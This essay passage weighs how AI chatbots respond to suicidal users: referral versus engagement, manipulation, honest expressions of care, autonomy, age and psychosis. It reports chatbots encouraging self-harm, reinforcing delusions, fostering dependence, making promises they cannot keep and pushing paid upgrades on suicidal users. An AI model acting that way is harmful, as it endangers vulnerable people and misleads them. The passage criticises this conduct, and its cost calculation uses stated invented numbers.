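| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

The scoring is strict, because a chatbot that fails a criterion in one version of a scenario fails it for the whole scenario. A language model did the scoring, and its ratings of reply quality matched clinicians' ratings only moderately well. No real teenagers took part.

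A paragraph of instructions greatly reduced dependence failures, which weakens the claim that chatbots inevitably foster dependence in young users. The unchanged figure for indirect suicide risk is a problem for both approaches, because a chatbot that hasn't noticed the danger can neither help a teenager stay safe nor refer them to a human. Common Sense Media would go further and have companies disable emotional support for teenagers unless they can build proper escalation and follow-up. That would not depend on spotting suicide risk, but it would turn away every teenager who was upset about a friend, including those who might have mentioned something worse later in the conversation.

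Mock and colleagues also read the reasoning that some chatbots produce before they reply. In 6% of cases, the chatbot identified a risk in its reasoning but skipped or put off a step the clinicians wanted, almost always because the teenager had already refused help. A reply that simply respects a 14-year-old's refusal leaves a child to manage the danger alone, though it may look considerate.

### What withdrawal costs

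Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that cutting off a person in crisis may amount to abandoning them. An assistant that is available at all hours and often asks how the user is doing has in effect invited them to confide. Confiding is a risk, and if the assistant then ends the conversation, the user may conclude that telling anyone is a mistake.

When a company designs an AI system only to refer suicidal users elsewhere, those users can feel abandoned even if the software has no relationship with them and no intentions. Doctors can refer patients without abandoning them because another doctor takes over, but a phone number on a screen doesn't guarantee that anyone will. This is a reason for the system to stay with the user until a person answers, but not to keep them company every night for months.

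A company may also feel that a harmful reply is worse than a missed chance to help, and most people would agree that endangering someone is worse than failing to rescue them. But a company with a referral-only rule has more responsibility than a bystander, because it writes the rule, applies it to people it has invited to use its product, and can foresee that many of them won't call. Kaveladze and colleagues would judge such rules by whether they reduce harm, provide care in proportion to need and respect people's autonomy, as public health ethics requires. It is still reasonable to give extra weight to the harm a chatbot causes. A family whose son died after a chatbot agreed that his life was hopeless has a different grievance from a family whose son died after reading a crisis line number and closing the app, but both deaths count when judging the rule.

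A referral-only rule mostly harms people with the fewest alternatives. A user with a therapist and a close sister loses little when the assistant gives a crisis number and stops, while someone who cannot afford care and has no local crisis line may lose the only listener they had. Common Sense Media replies that unsafe substitutes do not reduce inequality but expose already vulnerable people to new risks. That is true if talking to the chatbot is worse than having nobody, but if it is better than nobody and worse than a therapist, withholding it increases inequality. Nobody has the evidence to say which is true, and the answer may differ between chatbots.

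### Whose reasons for living

An AI that discusses reasons for living with a suicidal user can easily imply a view about what makes life worth living, which giving a crisis number does not. It might tell the user that family matters most, that suffering has a purpose or that suicide is a sin. Moral and religious objections to suicide protect some people, but a user who does not share the belief may feel even less understood. A company with a billion users would also be promoting one answer to a question on which people have long disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide treats religion, obligations to others, rationality and the meaning of life as separate debates.

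The assistant does not have to be neutral about whether the user survives, and it can say openly that it is there to help them stay alive. It can let the user name their own reasons for living, which may be their faith or their dog. If the user asks what makes life worth living, the assistant can mention what other people have said and ask whether any of it fits.

Even drawing out a person's own reasons, as counsellors do in motivational interviewing, steers them. Black and Forsberg, in *Ethical Challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, quote a definition in which the aim is to strengthen the person's motivation for a specific goal. The counsellor decides which answers to pursue with that goal in mind. Whether this becomes manipulation depends on how we define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts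 most accounts into three groups. The examples in this table apply them to a crisis conversation.

| What makes influence manipulative | A reply that would qualify | A more honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| It bypasses the person's reasoning | Steering the chat towards happy memories without saying why | "Good times can be hard to remember on a night like this. Would it help to talk about one?" |
| It tricks the person | "Everyone who knows you would be devastated", from an assistant that has no idea | "You said your sister rang on Sunday. What was that like?" |
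| It puts pressure on the person | "Think what this would do to your mother" | "Is your mother someone you'd want to talk about, or is that painful?" |

Philosophers have not agreed on what makes influence manipulative. Guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, because the target usually notices them. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery view the most influential but rejects it too. A practical test is whether the assistant could explain why it was asking a question without spoiling the question's effect. The user must also be free to answer "nothing" when asked what they have to live for. The assistant should then turn to helping them get through the night instead of trying to draw out a better answer. If it asks only about reasons to live and never about the pain, the user will probably notice.

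Every reply influences the user somehow, but that doesn't justify stronger tactics. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other but still may not shove a rival out of the door. The risk to the user's life is a stronger argument. Most people would forgive a friend who lied to keep someone on the phone until help arrived. But if a company made the same lie its policy, people would soon find out, and suicidal users would then have no reason to believe the assistant when it told them what a crisis line does.

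### Whether "I care about you" is honest

Kreitmair holds that a chatbot that writes "I care about you" is only imitating care. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* replies that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which an AI could plausibly do. This is a good defence of a chatbot writing "That sounds exhausting", but not of "I care about you", which implies that the user's death would matter to the chatbot, and no one has good grounds for claiming that about current chatbots.

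Promises can be just as misleading. Claude Opus 5 said it was "not going anywhere," but it could not guarantee that. The session might hit a limit or the company might retire the model, and in any case an AI cannot be there in person. A more honest message would be, "I'm an AI, so I can't be with you, but I can keep talking while you try your cousin."

Nepal and colleagues found that, after users refused help, chatbots acknowledged their limitations in an average of only 35.5% of replies, and newer versions did so less often in four of the five pairs compared. Ursula Whiteside told Frances that a chatbot should also refuse to play a therapist when a user sets up that role. She recommends that it repeat "I'm a machine" every time, but this could sound like a rejection. The reminder matters most when someone first discloses suicidal thoughts and when they begin to treat the chatbot as the one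 who understands them.

### Autonomy in a crisis

*From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, explains why suicide prevention seems to justify paternalism, or interfering with someone's choice for their own good. Suicide often deprives a person of a longer and better life. The person may also be acting on impulse, overwhelmed by present suffering, or ill with a mood disorder. In those cases the choice may not be fully their own, and interfering with it then takes less away from them.

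A suicidal person can still be capable of making some decisions. Kreitmair notes that medical ethics does not treat everyday irrationality or superstition as a loss of capacity. A man who is in no state to decide whether to end his life may be able to decide that his brother should not be told he is suicidal.

The more a helper interferes with a user's freedom, the more justification they need. Withholding dangerous information restricts that freedom very little, so modest doubts about the user's judgement are enough to justify it. Deceiving the user restricts it far more and therefore needs a stronger justification. Respect for autonomy mainly means letting the user choose whom to tell, which coping step to try and which reasons count.

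### A rough calculation

These considerations can be set against each other. Compared with a short referral, engagement is better when:

Δp × B + D > H + C

Δp is the change in the chance that the user reaches a person who can help, and B is the benefit of reaching one. D is the direct benefit of the conversation, H is the expected harm from bad replies, and C is the harm from dependence. C should leave out any drop in contact that Δp already includes, to avoid counting the same loss twice.

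Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 suicidal users each receive a short referral and 10% of them reach a person. For every 100 who do, that contact prevents two suicide attempts over the following year. Engaging with these users prevents four attempts through the conversation itself, but causes five through bad replies and three through dependence. If the same number of users reach a person either way, engagement leads to four more attempts than the referral.

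| Share who reach a person with engagement | Effect of the change in contact | Overall result compared with a referral |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 fewer attempts | 6 fewer attempts |
| 12% | 4 fewer attempts | No difference |
| 10% | No change | 4 more attempts |
| 8% | 4 more attempts | 8 more attempts |

The conversation itself helps equally in every row, so engagement does better than referral alone if it leads people to contact someone else, and worse if they confide in the chatbot instead. At 8% contact, the conversation would have to prevent more than 12 attempts, three times as many as assumed, to make up for the lost contact. If a company considered causing an attempt twice as bad as failing to prevent one, it would count H as ten instead of five, and engagement would then need to raise contact above 14.5%.

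Nobody has measured Δp for suicidal users, and it could be positive for one chatbot and negative for another. A chatbot that presents itself as the user's support, as some did in Nepal and colleagues' audit, could well reduce contact. Instructions may help prevent this. When the simulated teenagers in Mock and colleagues' study declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the extra prompt instructions and by 1.6 points with them.

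An average can also hide differences between users. Engagement might help people who have nobody to turn to while harming people who would otherwise have called a friend. A company could reasonably give more weight to the first group because they have no other help. It should still rule out some ways of raising Δp. For example, the system should not lie to users by inventing a worried friend, even if that might get more people to call.

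### Age, danger, psychosis and product

Younger users are at greater risk from bad replies, and an adult who learns of the danger can often do more for them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports a survey of 3,466 US adolescents, of whom 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger teenagers reported more of both. The survey relied on participants' memories and could not check what the chatbots wrote, but even much lower rates would be alarming. Kaveladze and colleagues, who otherwise favour engagement, want stricter safeguards for younger children and less freedom for them to decide what happens next.

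With a ten-year-old, the assistant should ask which adult feels safe, because the danger may be at home, and then quickly direct the child to that adult. With a 17-year-old, it can spend longer helping them choose an adult and work out what to say. Questions that help a teenager tell someone serve the purpose of the handoff, though Common Sense Media would rule out follow-up questions in both cases. The assistant has to know the user's age to tell these cases apart, but in Common Sense Media's tests, every chatbot except ChatGPT said it did not know, even when the tester had given an age at registration.

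The closer a user is to acting, the more urgently they need to reach another person. When danger is imminent, the assistant should press for emergency help and leave questions about purpose for later. It should also stay in the conversation, since the next few minutes may be the worst and the user may need encouragement to make the call. Someone who has passing thoughts of suicide but no plan has more time and is less likely to call a crisis line, so a conversation about whom to tell and what has helped before can add more to a referral.

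A supportive question can do harm when the user has psychosis, meaning they have lost touch with reality. When one of Common Sense Media's testers said that God had chosen her, ChatGPT suggested talking to a trusted adult but also asked what kind of mission or purpose she thought she had been chosen for. Asking about purpose may help a person in despair, but here it could strengthen a delusion. The assessment treats hallucinations and paranoid beliefs as emergencies that need same-day psychiatric care. An assistant should ask about safety and direct the user to urgent in-person care, without arguing with the belief or exploring it. It should also keep in mind that the relative it would normally suggest contacting may be part of the delusion. Transluce found that newer models are less likely to reinforce delusions, but some still do.

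What an AI system may properly take on also depends on the product it is part of. In *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, a character called AI Psychologist on the app CHAI asked for a no-suicide contract and suggested a paid upgrade to discuss suicidal thoughts further. Replika also suggested upgrading after a user expressed suicidal thoughts. Neither side of this debate could defend trying to sell an upgrade to someone who has just said they are suicidal.

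Companion apps carry a high risk of dependence because they sell attachment, but their users may also be hurt more than other systems' users if the character withdraws abruptly. The makers of these apps therefore need to plan how a character will step out of its role and bring in a person, and to test this before anyone needs it. A specialised service with clinicians on call can take on more, including a safety plan, because a clinician can check the plan and ring the user the next day. A general assistant has no such backup, so it should not become the user's therapist, but it can ask about suicide, listen, and stay in the conversation while the user contacts someone.
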